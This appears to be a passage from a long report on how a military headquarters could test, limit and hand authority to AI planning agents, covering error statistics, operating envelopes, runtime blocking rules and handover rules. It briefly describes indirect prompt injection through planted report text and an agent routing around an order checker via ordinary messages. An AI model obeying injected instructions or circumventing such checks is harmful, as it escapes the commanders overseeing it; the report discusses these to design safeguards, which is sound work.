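| DASH 2, July 2025 | No figure | Similar to people's; about 70% valid for one tool | No figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 48% valid | 97% valid for the best tool | No figure |
| MASH, May 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
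| DASH, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The Air Force may well have these numbers, since it compared crews with and without tools. Its public announcements leave out the last column, which covers the arrangement it intends to use. One DASH 3 participant called some of the software's outputs "80% solutions" that gave people a good foundation to build on. Nobody has published how good the plans were after people finished working on them.

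### From one function to a whole plan

Generating courses of action is one of 13 battle-management functions. Suppose software performed all 13 in succession, each was right 97 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent. As with the agent's 20-step task earlier, the chances multiply, and all 13 would be right with probability

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67.

About a third of the plans would contain at least one error, even though every tool had matched the best score in DASH 3.

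This calculation underestimates the share of error-free plans if the same few situations cause errors in every tool. The errors would then occur in the same plans, and as many as 97 per cent of plans could have none. It also underestimates the share if people catch mistakes along the way. If a check after each function corrects half of the errors, each function is right 98.5 per cent of the time and all 13 are right about 82 per cent of the time.

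The result is too optimistic if the tools do worse in a chain than they did in separate tests. The 97 per cent came from carefully prepared inputs, whereas a tool in the middle of a chain receives whatever the previous one produces. Even a correct output may use a label or format that the next tool misreads. If each function were right 90 per cent of the time under these conditions, all 13 would be right 25 per cent of the time.

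Minor and serious errors also both count as failures in the 67 per cent figure. A plan that ranks two suitable aircraft in the wrong order may still work, while one that overlooks a no-strike rule may be illegal.

A planner can avoid most of these assumptions by running the whole chain and grading the final plans, as MASH made possible for three functions. The arithmetic still provides a useful comparison. If three independent functions were each right 97 per cent of the time, all three would be right about 91 per cent of the time. If graders found only 70 per cent of the final plans sound, the developers should look first at the connections between the tools.

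### Whether a person improves the model's results

Researchers outside the armed forces have run many more experiments on people and AI working together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

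The results depended on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from the same original study illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

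Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, while people who are poor at it reject good advice as well as bad. An officer who is poor at the task may therefore replace good proposals from the AI.

These experiments mostly predate current generative AI, so the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated their review in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. As before, people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but trailed the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

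If the DASH 3 figures held in service, with people at 48 per cent and the best tool at 97, this research suggests that a person's review would lower the share of viable plans. That wouldn't mean the person should be removed, because a commander may have to approve a strike for legal or moral reasons that an average accuracy score doesn't measure. The participants in the experiments also differ from battle managers, who might be better at spotting a bad plan than at writing a good one within an hour. The Air Force could settle whether review lowers the share for its own crews by publishing the missing column.

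In *AutoAnalysis*, teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This evidence is a correlation, and it is fairly new, since the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the researchers had divided the parts in advance. But it supports the split described earlier, in which the agent compares the units and an officer judges whether the main effort can spare one.

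Combining separate judgements can work too. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* merged diagnoses from several physicians with those of language models, and the results were more accurate than either group's alone. The method helps when people and models make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between human and AI errors in its mathematical model, and links it to earlier evidence that people's judgements become less varied when they influence one another. An officer who sees the agent's proposal first may well be influenced in the same way. For the few moves that affect the main effort, the officer could write down a choice before seeing the proposal.

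Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how much they help their users. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave people advice from AI systems that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the confidence was more informative, people were more likely to be more accurate than both the AI and themselves working unaided. A planner should therefore record the agent's stated confidence during the test and check whether its mistakes are concentrated in the cases where its confidence was low. If they are, the officer can focus on those cases instead of reviewing every case equally carefully.

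People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions had turned out. Studies with such feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people also got feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't. In a war, a duty officer may not learn for days whether a move was sensible, so an exercise with quick feedback is a better place to learn the agent's weaknesses. Because officers can improve as they learn, a test of those new to the tool may understate what they could do after a month.

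A study can include all the right comparisons and still be too small. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who had AI help with the AI alone and found no significant difference. But the assisted physicians' odds of a correct answer could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's, and the division would learn little from a range that wide.

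### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent handles 300 test cases without failing. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent. So with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the division can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

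A 1 per cent failure rate is easily good enough for maintenance units. At 40 moves a day, it would mean one bad move every two or three days, each causing a delay of a few hours. The same clean record would give little reassurance for the unit that screens the main effort.

The calculation misleads if the test cases don't resemble the real ones. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions but very badly after a subtle change. Its actual success rate was closer to 25 per cent. Three hundred more trials in perfect conditions would not have revealed this. An enemy who learns which reports confuse the agent will try to send more of them, which makes the problem worse.

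The calculation also misleads if the trials aren't independent. The tools in DASH 2 produced thousands of solutions to only about 20 problems. If a tool misunderstands a problem, hundreds of its solutions may share the mistake. By the exact version of the same calculation, a tool that handled all 20 problems perfectly could still fail on up to about 14 per cent of new ones.

Graders can miss failures as well, particularly subtle ones such as the infrared weapon under cloud. If they notice only half, a clean record in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 2 per cent. If developers fix the agent after each failure and rerun the same cases, a clean record mainly shows that the agent can handle those cases, so the division should keep some cases that the developers have never seen.

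If the agent's true error rate is the assumed 5 per cent, the division would need roughly 1,000 independent, representative cases to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below the 6.25 per cent limit. Collecting them would take 25 days at 40 moves a day, or about four months at eight a day, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. Replaying old cases might take one night, but the result would apply to the plans, units and enemy of last year's exercises.

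## Limiting an allocation when the model's behaviour can change

Suppose the division grades 1,000 of the agent's maintenance moves, finds 50 mistakes and decides that a 5 per cent error rate is good enough. It measured that rate on one version of the model, with the memory and tools it had at the time, working on the reports that came in. The allocation covers moves the agent hasn't made yet, and the model, its memory, its tools or the reports may have changed by then.

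Safety engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. Here the claim is that the agent will get fewer than 6.25 per cent of maintenance moves wrong, and the evidence is the 1,000 graded cases. The argument is the reason for thinking those cases are a good guide to next month's. Richard and colleagues conclude that for agents the argument is the weak part. A headquarters can run every required test and record the results honestly, and still have little reason to expect the same performance in service.

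### What testers take for granted

To reach that conclusion, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argued that agents weaken all of them. The table lists seven, and the eighth is that a person can supervise the system, which depends on the person as much as on the software.

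| What the test methods assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | The behaviour is a whole sequence of steps, and two similar requests can lead to very different sequences |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent picks some of its own sources while it works |
| The system's connections are fixed before it enters service | People can add tools, databases and other agents later |
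| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on the one before, so a small early difference can spread |
| Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent breaks its goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Each agent works on another agent's output, which no tester supplied |

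Richard and colleagues analysed documents and did not test any agents. They inferred the effects from how agents work, and they warn that classified programmes and the informal practices of test ranges may already close some of the gaps. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they chose from their own contacts. Experiments by other researchers support the points about repeatability and ageing evidence. The point about objectives is harder to assess, because there is no accepted way to measure whether a change of priorities is sensible adaptation or drift.

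An update to the agent calls for more retesting than a change in a human officer, because it affects every watch at once and may produce no visible signs. No army grades 1,000 of an officer's decisions after each bad night, but a tired officer affects only one watch, and the people nearby can often see the tiredness.

### How a good result goes out of date

A model tends to do best on cases like those it learned from. Under different conditions, its error rate can rise even though the model is exactly the same, a problem known as distribution shift. In an invented breakdown of the division's test, 950 cases used reports less than two hours old, and the agent got 38 of them wrong, or 4 per cent. The other 50 used older reports, and it got 12 wrong, or 24 per cent. If the enemy jams the brigades' radios until half of all cases depend on old reports, the overall rate becomes

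(0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 24) = 14 per cent.

It would pass the 6.25 per cent limit as soon as about 11 per cent of cases depended on old reports.

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI (DoD, 2024) partly addresses this. It requires a separate set of test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. That helps with conditions the testers can imagine. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) focuses more on events that nobody foresaw. It describes a "fragility trap", in which a command hands functions to AI to react faster, and the AI then misses an unexpected event but keeps recommending decisions just as quickly. The argument is theoretical and predates current agents, but it matches the jamming example, in which the agent would propose moves at its usual rate while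 its errors nearly tripled.

The model's stated confidence might give some warning, if it is reliable. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it states 90 per cent confidence. Good calibration alone doesn't tell an officer which proposals to check. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and states 95 per cent confidence in every proposal, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the officer find the bad ones.

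*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and how well each model's confidence separated its successes from its failures. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Separation had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent that is well calibrated in an exercise may not remain so under jamming, when it might still state 95 per cent confidence but be right 86 per cent of the time.

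Supplier updates change the model itself. A new version usually has a higher score, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Updates may also arrive faster than the division can collect its 1,000 live cases. Freezing the model only partly solves the problem, because changes to its standing instructions, tools or runtime policies can also alter what it does.

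Memory can change an agent's behaviour without any update to the model. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents professional tasks in fields such as healthcare and finance, along with a few stored facts about the user's private life. One scenario tests whether knowing that the user likes to skim novels leads the agent to choose a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across the eight models tested, memories like this pushed 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories.

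These were worst cases that Dabas and colleagues had refined to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. When the researchers moved the memories to scenarios they hadn't been written for, the effect shrank to 85 per cent of its original size in one model and 41 per cent in another. Neither warnings in the instructions nor filters for relevance fully prevented the drift.

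They also found that memory software often dropped the context of a remark and stored it as a general instruction. In the division, a night-watch officer might tell the agent not to wait for one slow brigade to confirm a move. If the software stores this as a preference for speed over confirmation, the day watch inherits an agent that skips confirmation from every brigade. Wiping the memory after each watch would prevent this but remove much of what makes the agent useful. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a US Army research proposal, calls for planning systems that keep adapting to feedback and retain expertise when staff rotate.

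New connections affect both what the agent reads and what it can do. Ten tools form 45 pairs that might interact, and an eleventh adds ten more. A new source may also give the enemy a way to attack, because language models don't reliably separate information from instructions. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, a sentence planted in a report acts as a command. Richard and colleagues note that a report's content can be unsafe even if its format is correct and its values are within the normal range.

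### Declaring an operating envelope

The division can respond by limiting its claim to an operating envelope, the declared role and conditions within which a headquarters trusts a system to perform a function. The division's evidence supports the claim that this version of the agent moves maintenance units between support areas with an error rate of about 4 per cent when its reports are less than two hours old. No practical test could support the broader claim that the agent "reassigns units reliably".

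The best-developed form of this idea comes from self-driving cars. Their developers declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. Nobody can list every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges, so the tests have to cover the essential scenarios within the domain. Testers can sample from the declared conditions, and if these include night driving in rain but the tests don't, anyone can see the omission. Without a declared domain, a thousand successful trips might all have taken place on dry afternoons, and testers would have no list of conditions to check them against.

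*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes similar domains for AI in general, covering the application and the role of people as well as physical conditions. According to the paper, most audits examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. The method is harder to adapt to command and control, Richard and colleagues explain, because planners can't describe a contested battlefield in advance as they can describe roads and weather, and because an adversary is trying to make the system fail.

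A car can also detect rain, whereas a headquarters may not know that a report is false. And some of the boundaries change when the plan changes, as they did for the maintenance unit at the bridge.

The limits on what the agent may do alone should depend on things that someone can check during a watch, such as the age of a report or the version of the plan. If the agent may act alone only when every report it uses is less than two hours old, jamming will reduce the number of moves it can make alone, but needn't make it err more often on those moves. False reports that look fresh would still get through, and the best protection against them is probably to limit the agent to moves whose failure the division can withstand.

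*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) offers a practical format with entry conditions, conditions that must hold throughout, and exit conditions, each with a required level of confidence. In its example, one entry condition is that the vehicle doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds, so that it doesn't start something it would soon have to abandon. The division could use a similar condition to stop the agent from starting any move that wouldn't finish before the main effort sets off.

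The staff also have to notice when the agent has left its envelope. The DoD manual tells testers to examine how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the expected envelope. For the division, that means jamming the radios in an exercise and seeing whether the duty officer notices that the agent should no longer be acting alone. Simpson and colleagues would go further and regularly expose a command to small, controlled shocks so that it learns from them. This is a reasonable way to find boundaries the planners missed, provided the shocks happen in exercises or where mistakes would do little harm.

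### Judging the steps and blocking dangerous actions

An agent can choose acceptably but break the rules in the process. It might read yesterday's plan instead of today's and still choose a suitable maintenance unit, because the two plans happen to agree about that unit. Or it might choose correctly but message the unit before anyone has approved the move. Graders who saw only the final choice would mark both cases as correct.

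Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to judge the whole sequence of steps. In the division, the software should record which sources the agent consulted, how old they were, which tools it used and in what order. Graders can then apply simple rules about the sequence. For example, the agent must open the current plan before it chooses a unit, and must not contact the unit before the order goes out. These rules work even if the agent words its reasoning differently each time, because they apply only to its actions.

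Reading every record would take a long time, so a headquarters might want another language model to grade them. Richard and colleagues are cautious about this. In the first benchmark to compare such graders with experts' judgements of agents' work, no grader did well across all types of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Model graders seem useful for finding records that a person should check, but a certificate shouldn't rest on their grades alone.

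Grading finds mistakes after the event. For actions that could do serious harm, the division also needs a check before they take effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) is a small programming language for writing such checks. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and an enforcement step. For instance, when an agent starts a financial transaction, and the amount is above a set limit, the software requires the user to confirm it. A rule for the division could have the same form:

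- **Event:** the agent tries to send a tasking order.
- **Condition:** the unit is on the list of units protecting the main effort, or the list is older than the current plan.
- **Enforcement:** the software blocks the order and alerts the duty officer.

The second half of the condition matters because a correct rule with an outdated list would let the wrong order through. A named officer still has to keep the list up to date.

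Runtime rules can't replace judgement about the mission. "Do not endanger the main effort" is a clear instruction to an officer, but software can't check it until someone translates it into units, times and places, and some of the meaning will probably be lost. A checker also applies only to the actions that pass through it. If it covers only tasking orders and the agent can also send ordinary messages, a polite request to a unit commander could have the same effect as an order. Removing permissions the agent doesn't need is simpler than writing a rule for each one, and harder to get around.

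### Measuring variation between runs

A single correct answer to a dangerous case may be luck, so testers should run the same case several times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds five times out of five, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails also scores 1, which makes sense because staff can learn not to give it that task. Consistency was low for every model, even though Rabanser and colleagues had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it.

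They also reworded each instruction in five ways. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but harmless changes of wording still affected many of them. The division should therefore test the model on the same shortage, worded as each of its brigades would report it. The evidence comes from only 165 assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with one set-up for each, and none was military. The results are a good reason for the division to measure variation itself, but it shouldn't use these figures as estimates of its own.

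Five runs are too few for a case where failure would be serious. The calculation that put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 per cent after 300 clean cases puts it at 45 per cent after five clean runs, and it takes 29 to get below 10 per cent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) works out these figures for exam questions. Running each of 20 dangerous cases 29 times makes 580 runs, which a computer might finish overnight, but the results would not show how the model behaves in cases that were not tested.

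The same variation can be mistaken for an improvement. Richard and colleagues cite research on ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. If a supplier offers the division a second agent to check the first, the division should ask for repeated runs with and without the second agent.

Once the agent is in service, the division also has to distinguish normal variation from a real decline in accuracy. Suppose graders check its latest 200 proposals. If the error rate is 5 per cent, they should find about ten mistakes, and an alarm set at 17 or more will go off falsely in about one review in 40. If the true rate has doubled to 10 per cent, they will catch it about four times in five. But if it has risen to 7 per cent, which is already above the division's limit, they will miss it about three times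 in four. At eight proposals a day, it also takes 25 days to accumulate the 200 needed for each review. This monitoring can catch a large decline but will usually miss a small one, so the permission also needs an end date.

### Expiry dates, retests and a named owner

An ordinary approval lasts until someone withdraws it. Richard and colleagues recommend that approvals for agents expire unless someone renews them, and that a named person be responsible for the uncertainty that testing can't remove. That person should be able to suspend the agent without first proving that it has failed, because collecting the proof may take weeks. It also helps if that person isn't judged by how many moves the agent makes.

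Some events should trigger a retest before the expiry date, most clearly a new model version, a new tool or data source, a new kind of unit or a large change in the enemy's methods. The DoD manual already requires programmes to set criteria for testing after a system enters service, and to identify the measures they must evaluate again when sensors, data feeds or threats change. Under the manual, testers should also support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

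These requirements would suit the division's agent well, but the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover any agent built on a language model. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Pentagon planned as of March 2026 to revise its weapon-system testing policies by the end of the year. That plan responds to a recommendation about giving testers a say in how the department buys weapons, so the revision may not address the excluded kinds of AI.

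Not every change needs a full retest. US regulators let makers of medical devices agree in advance on a limited range of modifications, and Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea. The division might let the supplier correct a map symbol freely but require new tests for any change that affects which units the agent proposes. With a learned model, it can be hard to tell which updates need new tests, because an update meant to improve one behaviour may alter another. When in doubt, the division can replay its stored cases, which takes little effort.

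Changes caused by memory are harder to spot, since nobody announces them. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed, with its original memory, and give both versions a sample of the same live problems. If their answers increasingly differ, something the working agent has accumulated is probably responsible. A person has to review the differences, because the working agent may be right, having learned something true about the brigades. The method also requires continued access to the old model, which depends on who controls the supplier's updates.

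### A sample allocation record

The division can put all this on one page. The record below is for the unit-reassignment agent, and its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Move maintenance units between support areas |
| Allocation | The agent may order these moves without review; for all other units it may only propose |
| Version | The model, instructions, tools and memory settings that the division tested |
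| Evidence | 38 errors in 950 cases with fresh reports, or 4 per cent; 29 clean runs on each of 20 dangerous cases |
| Conditions for starting a watch | The list of protected units matches the current plan, and the agent's priorities match the commander's guidance |
| Conditions for every move | All reports are less than two hours old; the move will finish before the main effort sets off; the agent has made fewer than ten moves that day |
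| Forbidden actions | Ordering a move by any protected unit; editing the protected list; messaging units outside the tasking system; adding tools or other agents |
| Checks | Software blocks forbidden orders; graders review the steps as well as the choice in every batch of 200 proposals |
| Expiry | 60 days after the test |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the version; a new data source; a new kind of unit; 17 or more errors in a batch; growing disagreement with the frozen copy |
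| Fallback | The agent only proposes and the duty officer reviews; if its data or memory are suspect, the staff draft the moves without it |
| Owner | The chief of staff, by name, who may suspend the agent at any time |

The limit of ten moves comes from the earlier comparison of time lost. The division lost 20 minutes per move when the agent acted alone. With review, it lost 8 minutes per move plus a share of the two hours a day spent keeping the agent's picture up to date. At ten moves a day, that share is 12 minutes, so the total is also 20 minutes per move. On busier days, review takes less time and is also safer, so the agent should act alone only on quieter days.

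The fallback needs a similar calculation. Without the agent, the staff spend 20 minutes on each move, including coordination. They can probably find the 2 hours and 40 minutes needed for eight moves, but 40 moves in a day would take them more than 13 hours. The agent is most likely to leave its envelope on such a day, when the enemy is attacking and jamming the radios. The division should therefore decide beforehand which moves the staff will leave undone.

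## Transferring authority while an operation is under way

The division's allocation record lets the agent move maintenance units by itself while its reports are fresh, and requires the duty officer to review every move when the reports are out of date. Authority over these moves could pass between the agent and the officer many times on a day of heavy jamming. Each handover is also a decision, and the record doesn't specify who makes it.

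### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Automation is adaptive if the system changes the allocation, and adaptable if a person does. Adaptive software would withdraw the agent's permission as soon as a report was two hours old, while adaptable software would give the duty officer a switch to withdraw it. The choice determines who has the right to change the allocation, which is the last role in the authority table.

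Most experiments compare adaptive automation with a fixed allocation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes one in which people supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, they identified every target themselves. In another, software took over that job for everyone. In the third, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. People then noticed the most changes in the third condition, and both kinds of automation reduced their workload. In an earlier study, military air traffic controllers showed less strain when a planning aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

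There is less evidence on whether the system or the person should make the change. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Calhoun, which found that workload and performance were generally better when the person chose, and that people generally preferred this, but that few studies had compared the two. There is also little research on real applications. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes how US Army researchers searched a decade of aviation literature, retrieved 2,555 results (about half of them duplicates) and ended up with 13 articles that applied adaptive automation.

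The main drawback of adaptive automation is that people may not be able to predict it. An officer who doesn't know when the agent will take over has to keep checking, which can add to the workload the automation was supposed to reduce. Skilled operators may also refuse to let a computer decide when they need help.

Adaptable automation avoids this but also makes the person responsible for deciding when to hand over work. An overloaded officer may be too busy to hand any work to the agent. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) also cites evidence that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload, so the officer may not realise that it is time to hand over work.

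It seems best to let software withdraw the agent's permission automatically but require a person to restore it. A failure of the switching software would then be more likely to cause a delay than to give the agent authority it shouldn't have. Withdrawing permission still adds to the duty officer's work.

### A brief takeover by a machine

The best-established military example of adaptive automation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls and pulls the aircraft up when a fighter is about to hit the ground. The pilot may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit reports that a trainee lost consciousness from g-forces in an F-16 and survived because the system flew the recovery.

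The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the totals as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Navy will install the system on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

Several features make this takeover easy to justify. Engineers can calculate from height, speed and terrain whether the aircraft is about to crash. The system has one manoeuvre to perform, and nearly any delay would be fatal. The pilot can override it, and gets the aircraft back within seconds. Even so, the National Academies warn that the system may make pilots complacent. A headquarters makes few decisions like this. No instrument can measure whether a brigade is about to need its mechanics, and a bad decision to move them may take hours to reverse.

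### What should trigger a handover

Planners can choose among several triggers, each with its own weakness.

| Trigger | Example in the division | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The agent acts if the officer hasn't answered within five minutes | The limit ignores how dangerous the decision is |
| Event | When the main effort sets off, the agent may only propose | Somebody must have foreseen the event |
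| The person's workload or performance | When ten proposals are waiting, the agent takes the routine ones | Measurements can be slow or unreliable |
| The model's confidence | The agent passes on any proposal below 90 per cent confidence | Confidence may be high when the proposal is wrong |
| Lost communications | A brigade that loses contact moves its own units | One end may not realise that the link has failed |

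Workload is the most studied of these triggers. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that measures of performance take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, which may be too slow in combat. Bodily signals change faster, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that the sensors would work in rough field conditions. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes doctoral research in which Alexandre Kostenko estimated drone swarm operators' mental workload in real time and gave them extra help at the two highest levels. A headquarters could more easily estimate workload by counting unread messages.

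A learned model's own confidence is easy to collect, but using it as the trigger for handing decisions to an officer can leave many mistakes unreviewed. Suppose the agent gets 80 of 1,000 moves wrong and hands over every proposal with a stated confidence below 90 per cent. The officer receives 100 proposals, 40 of which are mistakes. The other 40 mistakes are among the 900 proposals that nobody reviews, an error rate of 4.4 per cent.

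Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that an agent can sound confident without being competent. Its calibration may also fail just when the division most needs a warning. A supplier's update could also raise the agent's stated confidence in general, so that it hands over fewer decisions even though nobody has changed the threshold. The division can still use low confidence as a reason for an extra handover, but high confidence shouldn't cancel a handover that another trigger requires.

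### The basic rule for a handover

A trigger shows that a handover might be needed. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much better the person's decision would be and how long it would take. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, value a decision by its expected quality minus the cost of waiting for it. In terms of losses, the machine should hand over if

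machine's error rate × cost of an error > (person's error rate × cost of an error) + cost of delay.

In an invented example, the machine is wrong 8 per cent of the time and the person 3 per cent. An error costs 100 and each second of delay costs 1. If the handover takes *t* seconds, the rule becomes

8 > 3 + *t*.

The handover to the officer breaks even if it takes five seconds. In that time the officer has to notice the alert, understand the problem, and choose and send an answer. If the officer needs 20 seconds, the expected loss is 23, compared with 8 if the machine decides. If an error caused a loss of 1,000, the break-even time would be 50 seconds. If instead each minute of delay added a loss of 1, as it might for a maintenance unit, the officer would have five minutes.

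The break-even time for a handover depends only on the difference between the agent's and the officer's error rates. In the earlier breakdown of the division's test, the agent's error rate rose to 24 per cent when its reports were old. If the officer still erred in 3 per cent of cases, a handover could take up to 21 seconds and be worthwhile. But the officer would probably be reading the same old reports, and if that raised the officer's error rate to 20 per cent, the break-even time would be only four seconds. Handing over because the data is bad therefore helps mainly if the person has another source, such as a telephone line to the brigade.

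The rule also requires the machine's error rate in current conditions, which the division may not have for a learned model. If the true rate in the first example is 5 per cent instead of 8, the break-even time falls from five seconds to two.

### Asking, waiting and then acting

When a system hands a decision to a person, the person may not answer. Scerri and colleagues learned this from their research group, where each member had a software agent that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. The first version learned from users' past choices when to ask them for a decision. If a user didn't reply, the agent waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided alone. Under this rule, one agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

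Their solution was to plan a whole sequence in advance. An agent might ask the user, wait for a set time, postpone the meeting to buy more time, ask again and finally decide by itself. The length of each wait matters a great deal. In the five-second example, suppose the officer answers after two seconds in 60 per cent of cases and otherwise never answers. If the agent waits two seconds and then acts, the expected loss is

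0.6 × (3 + 2) + 0.4 × (8 + 2) = 7.

This is better than the loss of 8 if the agent never asks. If it waits five seconds, the expected loss rises to 8.2, so asking is slightly worse than not asking.

Often the best option for a headquarters is to gain more time for a decision. The division could tell a unit to prepare to move but stay where it is for 15 minutes, so that the delay does less harm while the officer thinks. Scerri and colleagues used their revised system for more than six months and judged its many thousands of decisions sensible. Users also wanted to prohibit some actions outright, so the researchers added constraints that the agent could not break for the sake of convenience. Mistakes matter less in an office than in a division, but the division's list of forbidden actions serves the same purpose.

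### Flip-Team

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents Flip-Team, a five-step method for working out the best times to switch control of a moving machine.

1. **Make control part of the system's state.** A drone's state normally consists of its height and speed. Flip-Team adds an entry for who is in control, the human or the autonomous controller, so the mathematics can treat a switch like any other change in the system.
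2. **Set the costs.** Each controller has a running cost, which covers such things as distance from the target. A takeover also costs *h* on the human's side, for the effort of switching attention, and *a* on the machine's side.
3. **Estimate the person's propensity to override.** When the human has control, the machine can take over only if both agree. When the machine has control, the human may take over uninvited, which happens with probability *p*. A tired or very trusting person has a low *p*.
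4. **Work backwards.** Starting from the final moment, the method calculates the expected remaining cost at each step with either one in control. Call the saving from human control *D*.
5. **Choose the cheapest option.** The choices are to leave the machine in control, to rely on the human to override it, or to have the machine ask for a handover.

The threshold follows from the last step. Relying on an override saves *pD* on average and costs *h*, so it is worthwhile only if *D* is at least *h*/*p*. A request from the machine makes the takeover certain, at an extra cost of *a*. The added certainty is worth (1 − *p*) × *D*, so asking is better once *D* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*). There is room for an uninvited override between these two values only if

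*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*).

Below that threshold, relying on the person to step in is never the cheapest choice, and the machine should either keep control or ask.

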